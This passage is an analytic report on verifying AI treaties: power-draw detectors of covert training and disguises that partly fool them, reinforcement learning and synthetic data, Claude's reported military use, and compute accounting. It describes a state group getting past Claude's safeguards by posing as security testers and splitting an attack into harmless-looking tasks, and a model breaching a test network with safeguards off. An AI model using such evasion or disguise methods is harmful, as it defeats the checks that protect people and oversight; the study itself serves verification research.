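| Rahman and Tajdari | 95 percent on average for new disguises | 43 percent | Not measured |
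| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99 percent for three disguises out of four | 48 to 88 percent, or at least 98 percent with an added test | 28 to 69 percent of training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 95 percent in 43 of 46 settings | 27 percent of five-minute windows, but 87 percent of runs within a day | 93 percent more calculation |

Rahman and Tajdari ran their test over five rounds. In each round they invented new disguises to beat the current detector, then refitted the detector to catch them. A detector fitted only to ordinary work did badly, and missed one kind of disguised training entirely. Once it had been fitted to examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Inspectors would care most about disguises they had never seen, so the researchers repeatedly left one disguise out of the fitting and tested the detector on it.

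The table's 95 percent average comes from those tests and excludes the final round, in which the attackers could study the detector's inner workings. Average detection in that round was 43 percent for one family of disguises and 87 percent for the other. Keeping the detector secret would therefore help inspectors, but a treaty partner would probably want to know how it worked before agreeing to its use.

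Training on several chips at once was harder to hide. The detector caught at least 99.6 percent of it in each of the four multi-chip disguises. This is encouraging because the largest models need thousands of chips to train, but the experiments used at most eight.

Gargiulo and Kulp's main detector often missed their hardest disguise because it classified each five-second recording as a whole. When they added a test for the brief quiet moment of the weight update, detection rose to at least 98 percent. They had tuned this test to flag none of their inference or non-AI recordings, but it produced extra false alarms when they tuned it on some recordings and tried it on others.

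The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown. A run would therefore take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long on the same chips.

In the simulated data centre, only one of the eight types of disguise hid more than a quarter of the five-minute windows. In its strongest form, it hid 73 percent of them without slowing the chips, but it made the training less efficient. A small language model trained this way needed 93 percent more calculation to reach the same quality, or 81 percent more after the researchers tuned the settings in the cheater's favour. With 93 percent more calculation, a 30-day run would take 58 days.

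A longer run also gives inspectors more time. The researchers simulated 200 days of training with this disguise and combined the evidence from successive windows. They caught 44 percent of the runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Watching for longer would not necessarily have caught the rest, because the evidence did not build up over time for about one run in eight.

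Rahman and Tajdari conclude that detectors have the advantage over disguises. Their data reasonably support this, but in all three studies the same people built the detectors and chose the disguises. A government could spend years working on disguises, and it might accept a doubled computing bill that would deter a company. Nobody knows whether the 93 percent penalty, measured on a model with 30 million weights, would be as large for a model thousands of times bigger.

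Honest operators may also remove the signal unintentionally. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) describes engineers' proposals to smooth the power swings for the sake of the grid, using batteries and software changes. An outside meter might then record a nearly flat load whatever the chips were doing. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors could place a meter between the chips and the smoothing equipment, or on the equipment itself. Either placement would bring inspectors further into the building, which operators would have to agree to in advance.

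### How many alarms inspectors would face

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent sounds low, but it applies to every five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows:

*288 × 0.01 = 2.9 false alarms a day at one site*

If the windows were independent, an honest site would have no alarms on only about one day in eighteen. Across 1,000 sites, inspectors would face nearly 2,900 false alarms a day. Rahman and Tajdari's study had false alarms in 3.1 percent of half-minute recordings, a rate that would produce almost 90 a day from a single chip. They note that inspectors could choose a stricter threshold but would then miss more training.

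Kimpson fitted a detector of the same general type to recordings from one chip, then ran it continuously on that chip. It raised three alarms in just under half an hour of ordinary answer generation, or about six an hour. The test was too short to estimate the long-run rate well, and that rate could be as high as 16 an hour. The detector raised no alarms in more than eight hours with the chip idle.

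Inspectors can do much better if they wait for evidence to accumulate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham compared the score of each window with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows in which the main job was inference. Let *p* be roughly the share of those windows that scored at least as high. The method gives the new window a weight and multiplies the weights of successive windows together:

*weight = 1 ÷ (2√p)*

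A window in the middle of the range has *p* = 0.5 and a weight of 0.71, so it shrinks the running product. A window that beats all 5,000 has a weight of about 35, and two in a row multiply to about 1,250. The alarm goes off when the running product passes 1,000, so the method could catch an obvious training run within ten minutes. For a compliant site the weights average one, and the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most 0.1 percent if the windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the method raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15 percent.

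At 0.1 percent per site per day, the workload becomes manageable:

*1,000 sites × 0.001 = 1 false alarm a day*

An inspectorate could plausibly follow up one alarm a day. If one of the 1,000 sites were training AI, about half of that day's alarms would be genuine. Under the five-minute rule, about one in ten would be genuine, even if every window at that site raised an alarm.

This arithmetic assumes that false alarms occur at random, but some would not. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that had a rhythm similar to training but did not train a model. These included a repetitive non-AI program, customer requests that arrived at regular intervals, and a cycle in a chip's own power controller. Three more elaborate detectors each labelled at least 97 percent of the recordings of each load as training. A compliant site with such a load could set off the alarm day after day, and collecting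 more data would only strengthen the false result. Inspectors could keep a list of the known rhythms at each site, but they would first have to examine its equipment.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove that the state has cheated. After finding traces of uranium enriched to 84 percent in Iran, inspectors could look for a larger quantity. In a data centre, inspectors would need records of the computing work or a way to repeat it, because a longer power recording would show the same rhythm.

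### What a training alarm leaves open

The 2026 experiments show that it was too strong to claim that the kind of work a chip does leaves "no physical traces". Chips that train a model in the usual way draw power differently from chips that run one (inference), and an outsider can measure the difference on a single chip. But the evidence for large sites still comes from simulation, and some newer training consists mostly of inference, which could make the difference harder to detect.

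Even a correct alarm may not mean that the computing produced a finished model. One of the five look-alike loads performed every step of training but discarded the weight changes. Its power draw was identical to that of real training, so power measurements could not distinguish the two. A cheater would gain nothing from running such a load, but an operator accused of training could claim to have been running one.

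Inspectors also can't learn much from the rhythm about the amount of training. If a treaty allowed small runs and forbade large ones, both would show the rhythm, so inspectors would have to estimate how much calculation had taken place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power draw alone sets only a loose limit on that amount.

None of the three studies tried to detect purpose, and their methods could not do so. Engineers could train the same image-reading model on photographs of crops or of tanks. In either case, the chips would make the same passes, update the same number of weights and exchange data at the same intervals. Rahman and Tajdari's monitor cannot tell a farming tool from a targeting system because it cannot read models or data. They present this lack of access as an advantage, since it makes operators more likely to accept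 the monitor.

The rhythm of training is more like evidence of reprocessing than like a high enrichment level, because it shows the kind of work being done but not its purpose. Inspectors who found signs of reprocessing at Yongbyon knew what kind of work North Korea had done there, but Japan does the same work for its power stations. A power meter could help to enforce a ban on all model training at a particular site, but not a ban on training models for military use.

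## Reinforcement learning: training that looks like ordinary use

A power meter can reveal training when the chips repeat the same short cycle all day. They do this during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict existing text. Developers now often add a stage called reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems. In this stage the chips usually spend most of their time running the model and much less changing its weights.

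### How a model learns from its own attempts

Qin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Seer*, a paper from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, describe a loop that repeats many times:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, typically 8 to 16. Engineers call this the rollout, and it is ordinary inference.
2. A grader scores the answers. It can be a program that checks a mathematical result, a set of tests for computer code, or another AI model.
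3. Software compares the scores of answers to the same problem.
4. The chips run forward and backward passes on the answers and update the weights, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.
5. The new weights replace the old ones on the chips that write answers.

A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) makes the comparison in step 3 with a short formula:

*training signal = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores*

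Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every signal is zero, and the model learns nothing from the chip time used to generate them.

### How much of a run is generation

Published estimates of the share of each training round spent generating answers range from about half to nearly all. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49 percent with answers of ordinary length and 58 percent with longer reasoning. In *RollPacker* (2025), generation took about 70 percent of the time, grading 5 to 13 percent and training 21 to 23 percent. Qin and colleagues measured generation at 63, 84 and 87 percent on three production workloads.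 In *History Rhymes* (2025), it exceeded 95 percent when engineers let answers run to 32,000 word fragments or more.

Long answers raise the share because a model writes one fragment at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the weights from memory again. Training handles whole answers at once. The chips therefore spend much of the generation stage waiting for memory, and do less arithmetic than the hours suggest. By the usual rule, generation takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each fragment and training about 6. If the developer trains on every answer, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP:

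*2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25 percent*

A treaty that counted chip-hours would treat such a run as mostly inference, and one that counted FLOP would treat it as mostly training.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives unusually full figures for Olmo 3 32B Think, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. The model's reinforcement learning took 68,500 chip-hours to generate answers and 27,400 to train on them, so generation was 71 percent of the total. The training chips were idle about three-quarters of the time while answers were being generated, and they drew 130 to 220 watts each, compared with about 600 for the generating chips. Morrison and colleagues call the generating side "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

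### Generating in one place and training in another

Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, distinguish three ways to run the two kinds of work on chips. The same chips can take turns at both jobs. Separate groups can each do one job and wait for each other, or they can work in parallel, with the training group using slightly out-of-date answers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a Chinese model whose reinforcement learning ran on shared chips. Other recent systems increasingly use separate groups in parallel, according to *ReFlow* (2026).

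The chips that generate answers and the chips that train on them need not be in the same building. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion weights on answers generated by contributors' machines around the world, some of which could use consumer graphics cards. Only the central machines updated the weights, but the generating machines did most of the computing. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a smaller test with 16 training chips in one data centre and 8 generating chips in another, and explains that companies split the work this way when they have spare inference capacity elsewhere.

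Generation can also run on chips that are serving paying customers. *ROSE* (2026) presents a system that fits generation around customer requests. An inspector at such a site would find a genuine commercial service, but some of the chips' output would be going into a training run.

Generating sites do differ from ordinary services in how often they load new weights. They need them after every update or every few updates, while a commercial service loads them only when the company changes the model. At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-weight model is a 64-gigabyte file. Inspectors who could measure incoming traffic might notice a large transfer every twenty minutes, even if encryption hid its contents.

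In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the text of answers can get through but the data exchanged in distributed training cannot. Reinforcement learning complicates this proposal because it can transfer data less often. Conventional training may exchange data on the scale of the whole model about once a second. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate answers need that much only once a round, and a modest link of one gigabit a second could deliver 64 gigabytes in under nine minutes. Inspectors could set a tighter limit and still let answers through, since a few hundred long answers come to only tens of megabytes of text. But engineers are already shrinking the transfers by sending only the weights that changed, as *AReaL-DTE* (2026) does.

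### An example with 1,000 chips

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips and spends 80 percent of chip time on generation. If both stages share all the chips, each 20-minute round has 16 minutes of generation and 4 of training. Sixteen minutes is realistic for a 32-billion-weight model, whose generation stage typically lasts 15 to 20 minutes according to *SortedRL* (2026). If each stage has its own chips, 800 generate continuously while 200 train, and a round still takes 20 minutes. Assume one weight update per round, as the batch sizes in Sharma and colleagues' experiments imply.

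| Arrangement | Chips | Work in each round | What a perfect detector of weight updates finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 800 | 20 minutes of generation | Nothing |
| Separate groups | 200 | 20 minutes of training | One update |
| Shared chips | 1,000 | 16 minutes of generation, then 4 of training | One update |

If the 800 chips are in a separate building, even a perfectly accurate detector of weight updates can't link that building to training, so inspectors would have to find the other 200 chips.

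On shared chips, whether inspectors detect training depends on how long they record. A five-second recording at a random moment has a one-in-five chance of falling in the training stage, but only about a 1-in-240 chance of catching the update. The update was the clearest sign of training in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments, but they made sure every training recording contained at least one. Inspectors would need to record continuously or recognise training from the backward pass alone.

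A meter on the whole building would have a different problem, because the training chips might use only a small share of the power. If each chip drew as much power as in the Olmo run, the 800 generating chips would use 480 kilowatts and the 200 training chips between 26 and 44, or 5 to 8 percent of the total. Kimpson and colleagues gave small training and fine-tuning jobs 10 percent of the power in their simulated data centre and treated them as innocent background. A tracker calibrated that way might also treat the training half of a reinforcement-learning run as background. If the training chips were better organised and never waited, they would use up to 20 percent of the power. At that share, the tracker still detected every conventional training run in the simulation.

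Generation may produce its own pattern of power use. When all the answers must be finished before training starts, a few very long ones delay the whole round. In *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish stood idle for about 76 percent of the generation stage. The building's power use would fall towards the end of each round and then recover, a pattern there is no reason to expect from customer demand. It would be hundreds of times slower than the one Kimpson and colleagues' tracker follows, so inspectors would need a different test. Developers also want to eliminate the idle time. The DeepSeek engineers keep a steady number of answers in progress, which saves money and would flatten the pattern.

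### What the 2026 experiments left out

None of the three detection experiments included reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp also left answer generation, which makes up most of reinforcement learning, out of their inference recordings. Kimpson and colleagues excluded training that lacks a pattern that repeats about once a second.

In the closest test, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training by mixing it with 2 to 20 times as much inference. Their detector caught an average of 87 percent of the disguised training without earlier examples of that disguise. The proportions are similar to those in the shared-chip example, where generation takes four times as long as training. But every chip in the test did some training, so the result can't be applied to the 800 chips that only generate.

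### Making data for a later model

Developers also use models to write training material for other models. This synthetic data can include worked solutions, sample conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. The operator runs a finished model, saves the text and can train on it months later in another country, without the regular delivery of new weights that reinforcement learning needs.

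For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues generated data on Frontier, an American government supercomputer with AMD chips, and trained the models on Nvidia chips in Texas. Generating the data took about 4.9 million chip-hours, more than three times as many as all the final training runs combined. Energy is a fairer comparison, because the AMD figure counts each half of a chip separately and each half is less powerful than an Nvidia chip. Based on the team's power and overhead figures, generating the data took about 2,030 megawatt-hours and the final training runs took 1,950.

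An inspector at Frontier would have seen inference and could not have told from the chips whether the text was meant for readers or for training. A power meter might even have raised a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference can have a regular cycle resembling that of training.

### Better results without any training

An operator can also get more from a finished model by spending more inference on each problem. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of being right and a checker can recognise a right answer, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

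*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Repeated attempts don't help if the model has no chance of finding the answer, and they help much less where answers are hard to check, as with many military and political judgements.

Generating fifty answers of 10,000 fragments each with a 100-billion-weight model takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training such a model on 10 trillion fragments takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 60 million times as much. The extra attempts don't change any weights, so a detector of weight updates would miss them. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) notes that extra inference "can add genuinely new capabilities absent a new training run".

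### Is "training" still a useful category?

Some of this evidence suggests that "training" is becoming a less useful category for rules. During reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 32B Think trained on 18.7 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the 6 trillion used in its pretraining. Across the two model sizes, this stage raised scores by 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and by 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning. It would add very little to the total under a rule that counted only the FLOP used to update weights. Daley says training compute is defensible to monitor in the near term but is not a permanent proxy for capability. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but concede that future agreements may have to cover inference or later stages of training.

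However, a model's output changes weights only when some chips train on it, whether to update the same model through reinforcement learning or to train a new one on synthetic data. Jaghouar and colleagues distributed the generation around the world but kept the updates in one place. Pretraining also still takes more computing than reinforcement learning, at least for Olmo, whose 32-billion-weight model needed about 1.05 million chip-hours of pretraining, eleven times as many as the reinforcement learning that followed. Frontier companies may divide their computing differently. Daley describes a large frontier run as "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs so many chips and so much power and coordination.

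The case for keeping the category is strong for new models built from scratch and weaker for improvements to existing ones. The training half of Olmo's reinforcement learning took 27,400 chip-hours, which 38 chips could supply in a month. Those chips would fit in a few server cabinets. A frontier model would need many more, but nobody outside the companies that build such models knows how many.

Two measurements would help decide whether rules can cover training alone. The first is the smallest amount of computing on weight updates that produces a large gain in capability. To find it, researchers could start several runs from the same model, vary the computing used for updates and for generation separately, and compare the test scores. The second is the smallest group of training chips that inspectors can reliably detect beside a much larger group doing inference. Rules on training can still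 work if large gains need more chips than that, but if they need fewer, the rules will have to cover inference as well.

The detection test looks feasible now, because Sharma and colleagues have measured the power of real reinforcement-learning runs on up to 80 chips, in all three arrangements, as part of work on saving electricity. A team could apply the 2026 detectors to power recordings from similar runs, with separate meters on the generating chips, the training chips and the building's supply.

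## One AI model in commercial and military service

If rules must cover inference, inspectors will face finished models with both civilian and military customers. One of these is Claude, a family of language models from the American company Anthropic. Office workers use Claude to draft documents, and programmers use it to write code. The US military has also used it, reportedly inside a system that helped choose bombing targets in Iran.

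### Claude inside Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the American data-analysis company Palantir, is software that combines intelligence from many sources to help military staff find targets and plan strikes. In 2024 the Pentagon agreed to extend it to thousands of users at five of the headquarters that direct American forces (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024).

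The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

Anthropic has confirmed that the Pentagon was using Claude when the war began. Two days before the attack, its chief executive said the military was using the model for work including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). On 5 March he offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost so that troops would not lose it "in the middle of major combat operations" (Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

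Neither statement mentions Maven. That link comes from news reports, including *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026). It is plausible because, according to Scientific American, Anthropic had offered Claude since late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to "secret". But nobody has published what Claude did inside Maven, and a language model can do jobs as different as summarising reports for an analyst and ranking buildings to bomb.

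### The school in Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to press reports citing US officials, American forces were involved, and the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had not done so by 26 November.

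Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if an old record listed the building as military, because the software could then have recommended it while working as designed.

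Claude's role in the strike is even less clear. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Stan reports that Amodei said the use had not broken Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes a human made the final decision at Minab, but the Pentagon has published nothing to confirm this. Iran has accused the United States of using both Maven and Claude against it (International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026)), but Iran is a party to the war and cannot see inside the American system.

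Amodei's answer matters for verification regardless of what the inquiry found. He could not tell how the customer had used the model in a particular strike, even though his company had built it and had a contract with the customer, and a foreign inspector with a power meter would know far less.

Since the strike, the US command for the Middle East has tightened its targeting procedures and used AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The same kind of software can therefore propose a target or catch a mistaken one, so even "military targeting" describes its purpose only roughly.

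### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to allow the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei objected to the surveillance on principle. He objected to the weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable, and wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon insisted on terms permitting "any lawful use".

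In January 2026 the US military used Claude through Palantir during an operation in Venezuela. Anthropic executives reportedly expressed concern to Palantir, though Anthropic later denied objecting, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*.

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a label that Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes as historically reserved for US adversaries. The formal letter arrived on 4 March, four days into the war. Hegseth designated the company under two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds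 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The case partly concerned how much control a developer keeps over a model after deployment. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic was interfering in how the military could use its technology in sensitive operations. Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company cannot see what it is doing, control it or shut it down (Axios' *Anthropic* (2026)). The appeals court's majority still worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic's reply does not fully answer that worry, even if it is correct. A developer may have trained a model to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps that training wherever its weights are deployed.

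An outsider would struggle to verify either of Anthropic's limits. Whether a weapon is fully autonomous depends on what people do after the model produces its output. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, so each target can get more time than that, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators' time for review is "exceedingly small". An officer who approves every recommendation after a glance still formally counts as a human in the loop, and measurements in a data centre would not show how carefully the officer looked.

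### What separates the uses

Four kinds of evidence could help to tell Claude's military work from its civilian work.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of requests | The task | The user, and the developer if it runs the service | The same words can serve either purpose |
| Customer's identity | Who is asking | The seller | Buyers use front companies, and armies also do office work |
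| Contract | What the parties agreed to | The parties | It records a promise, which the customer may break |
| Network | Whether the work runs on a classified system | The government | Much classified work has nothing to do with weapons |

None of this evidence is a property of the chip. A request reaches the chip as numbers, which the chip multiplies in the same way whatever they represent. The wording of a request may not reveal its use either, since "List the buildings whose use has changed since these photographs" could come from a city tax office or a military targeting team.

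A buyer's identity is easier to check than the content of its requests, and companies already refuse some customers because of who they are. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon had listed as Chinese military companies. Under such a rule, the seller does not have to judge each request, but the rule also blocks the firms' harmless work and misses any buyer who hides the connection.

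In the dispute over the supply chain designation, Amodei reads the law as barring defence contractors from using Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract but allowing them to use it for everything else. On that reading, an engineer could ask Claude to check the same page of code twice, once for a missile under a Pentagon contract and once for an airliner, and only the first request would fall under the designation. To tell the two requests apart, an inspector would have to know which contract each was for.

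A model's use on a classified network is stronger evidence of a government customer. According to The Washington Times (2025), Anthropic sells separate models called Claude Gov that only people working in classified environments can use. But governments would be least willing to let foreign inspectors into classified networks, and the users of these networks include intelligence agencies and national laboratories as well as combat units.

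Military AI work can also run outside military buildings. According to a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT in Iran Herald's *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief argued in a sworn declaration in June 2026 that the data centres running Grok, Elon Musk's commercial chatbot, should be treated like munitions plants in future conflicts. RT has an interest in the story, and the declaration supported the government's side in a lawsuit over the sites. If the report is accurate, the Pentagon regards these commercial data centres as part of its arsenal.

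### How developers screen requests

A developer that runs its own service can screen requests at several points. It trains the model to refuse some tasks. Smaller programs called classifiers scan each request, and the reply as the model generates it. They can stop the exchange if the text looks like an attempt to break into a network, for example. Staff and software also search an account's history for patterns that no single request would show.

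Determined users can get around these checks by hiding their purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers told the model that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic eventually noticed and banned the accounts, but the group had already broken into a few of its targets. Real security testers make the same requests every day, so a filter strict enough to stop the hackers would also have blocked many of the testers.

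All this screening requires access to the text, and Anthropic says it has none on the Pentagon's networks. If a user there asked for something the contract forbade, the only safeguard would be the model's training to refuse, unless the Pentagon ran its own checks. Anthropic has also said that the Claude Gov models refuse less often when they handle classified material. An intelligence analyst studying an enemy's weapons needs a model that will discuss weapons, but the change weakens the one restriction that still works when the developer cannot see the text.

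Developers of open-weight models have even less control. Anyone can download such a model, run it on private chips and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten. The institute cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the latest closed ones. Even so, a developer's screening may hold back a given capability for only a few months.

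A treaty inspectorate could ask to read the requests to Claude directly. It would then see companies' trade secrets and a military's target lists, because Claude is deeply integrated into both commercial and military work.

### How little computing harm can take

Nuclear inspectors can tolerate a few grams of missing uranium because a bomb needs kilograms. Many harmful uses of AI have no comparable minimum. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. It succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*,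 2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. On the other hand, the institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. The result does not mean that $168 will buy entry to a well-defended company, but the cost could rise a great deal and still be small. Suppose a chip rents for $4 an hour:

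*$168 ÷ $4 = 42 chip-hours*

A data centre with 1,000 chips supplies that much computing in two and a half minutes. If a real attack needed a hundred times as much, the same data centre could supply it in just over four hours. An inspector who knew the site's total computing for the day to within 1 percent, which would be remarkably accurate, could not tell whether one attack of the smaller size had taken place.

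Military analysis can be just as small. Nobody has published how much text Claude processed for the strikes on Iran, but suppose analysts gave a model with 100 billion weights 100,000 word fragments about each of 1,000 targets. At two FLOP per weight for each fragment:

*2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP*

A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP a second would finish in about 56 hours, so three chips could do the work in a day.

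Limits on large amounts of computing may still help at the training stage. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed the institute's test in every attempt. A rule on large training runs could delay a model that can pass, but once such a model exists, the rule would not reveal who uses it for an attack.

### Export rules and military end use

Governments already require companies that sell chips abroad to judge what the chips will be used for. Under US export regulations, a seller needs a licence to send many kinds of ordinary electronics and computers to China and a few other countries if it knows that the buyer intends them for a "military end use" or is a "military end user". Military end use covers building the item into a weapon and anything that supports the operation, maintenance, development or production of military equipment. Military end users include armed forces, national police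 and intelligence agencies, and any organisation whose work supports military end uses.

Under these regulations, a seller who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence. The Commerce Department, which enforces the regulations, publishes a list of known military end users but warns that it is incomplete. Sellers are expected to look for red flags: an order that does not fit the buyer's business, a customer with no business history, a refusal of routine installation, or a shipping agent named as the final destination. Guidance on AI chips issued in May 2025 added data centres that cannot show they have enough power and cooling for the chips they ordered. A seller who finds a red flag must investigate before shipping, but otherwise may generally rely on what the buyer says.

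These checks can catch a careless front company. They work less well against a real business with both civilian and military customers, such as a Chinese cloud company that rents chips to a carmaker and a missile designer. The seller judges the intended use once, before delivery, but the buyer can change how it uses the chips for years afterwards. American officials visit some buyers, but in China they need the government's cooperation. A visit can confirm only that the chips are where the buyer said they would be.

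For the most powerful AI chips, the United States relies instead on a performance threshold. A seller needs a licence to export any chip above it to China, whoever the buyer is and whatever the purpose. Officials can check a chip's performance on its specification sheet, much as inspectors under the 2015 Iran deal could check enrichment against a fixed limit. But the threshold covers chips for hospitals as well as armies, so officials deciding whether to grant a licence still have to ask what the buyer will do with them.

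## Checking declared work instead of searching for forbidden work

Nothing about a chip shows whether its work is civilian or military, and even training can look like ordinary use. A treaty could work without such a sign if it required operators to declare everything they run. Inspectors would check the declarations and investigate anything left unexplained. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar when they count all of Japan's plutonium regardless of its use and pursue missing material without knowing its purpose.

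### What a nuclear balance can detect

Sealed fuel assemblies can be counted, so a store's records should match the physical count exactly. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted for* treats any gap there as a sign of a problem to investigate, such as an accounting mistake. A plant that makes fuel from uranium gas, however, handles loose powder, some of which sticks in pipes and filters, so its records rarely balance exactly.

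Suppose such a plant handles uranium enriched to 4 percent. The error figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Uranium (kg) | Typical measurement error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000 | 4 |
| Received | 10,000 | 10 |
| Shipped | 9,900 | 10 |
| Closing stock | 2,085 | 4 |

*2,000 + 10,000 − 9,900 − 2,085 = 15 kilograms unaccounted for*

Independent errors partly cancel, so the error in the result is smaller than their sum:

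*√(4² + 10² + 10² + 4²) ≈ 15 kilograms*

Measurement error alone would often produce a gap of 15 kilograms. If inspectors raised an alarm only for gaps above 45 kilograms, three times that size, a plant with no theft would set it off about once in 740 balances. But they would catch a theft of 45 kilograms only half the time, and a theft of 15 kilograms about one time in 44.

How accurate a material balance must be depends on the smallest amount of material that matters. An error of 45 kilograms is acceptable at this plant because that much 4 percent uranium contains 1.8 kilograms of uranium-235, and one significant quantity at that enrichment is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. In a plutonium plant, an error of the same size could hide more than five significant quantities.

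### A balance for chips

The computing version starts from what the chips could have done:

*capacity = declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder*

The simplest unit is the chip-hour, one chip available for one hour. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors confirm 4.3 million for a training run, 1.7 million for answering customers and 1 million of idle time. That leaves 200,000 (just under 3 percent) unexplained. This is about a fifth of the chip time that Olmo's 32-billion-weight model needed for pretraining, but seven times what it needed for the training half of its reinforcement learning. The unexplained time could therefore be harmless under a rule about new models but serious under a rule about improving existing ones.

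As Scher and Thiergart describe the aim, a data centre would keep a register of its work, let inspectors verify it, and then show that too few chip-hours remained for a violation.

Inspectors can count chips as they count fuel assemblies, but the computation chips do has to be measured, like loose powder. Inspectors can weigh a uranium stock again next week, but they can't go back and measure last week's chip-hours. They can, however, repeat a calculation to see whether it gives the same result, and there is no equivalent check for uranium that has left the plant.

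Even an honest operator may have trouble accounting for all its chip-hours. Suppose it declares a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Well-run training commonly achieves about half the peak, which would take 3.3 million chip-hours. If the operator's software achieved only 40 percent, the run took 4.2 million. Inspectors who assumed 50 percent would find over 800,000 chip-hours unexplained.

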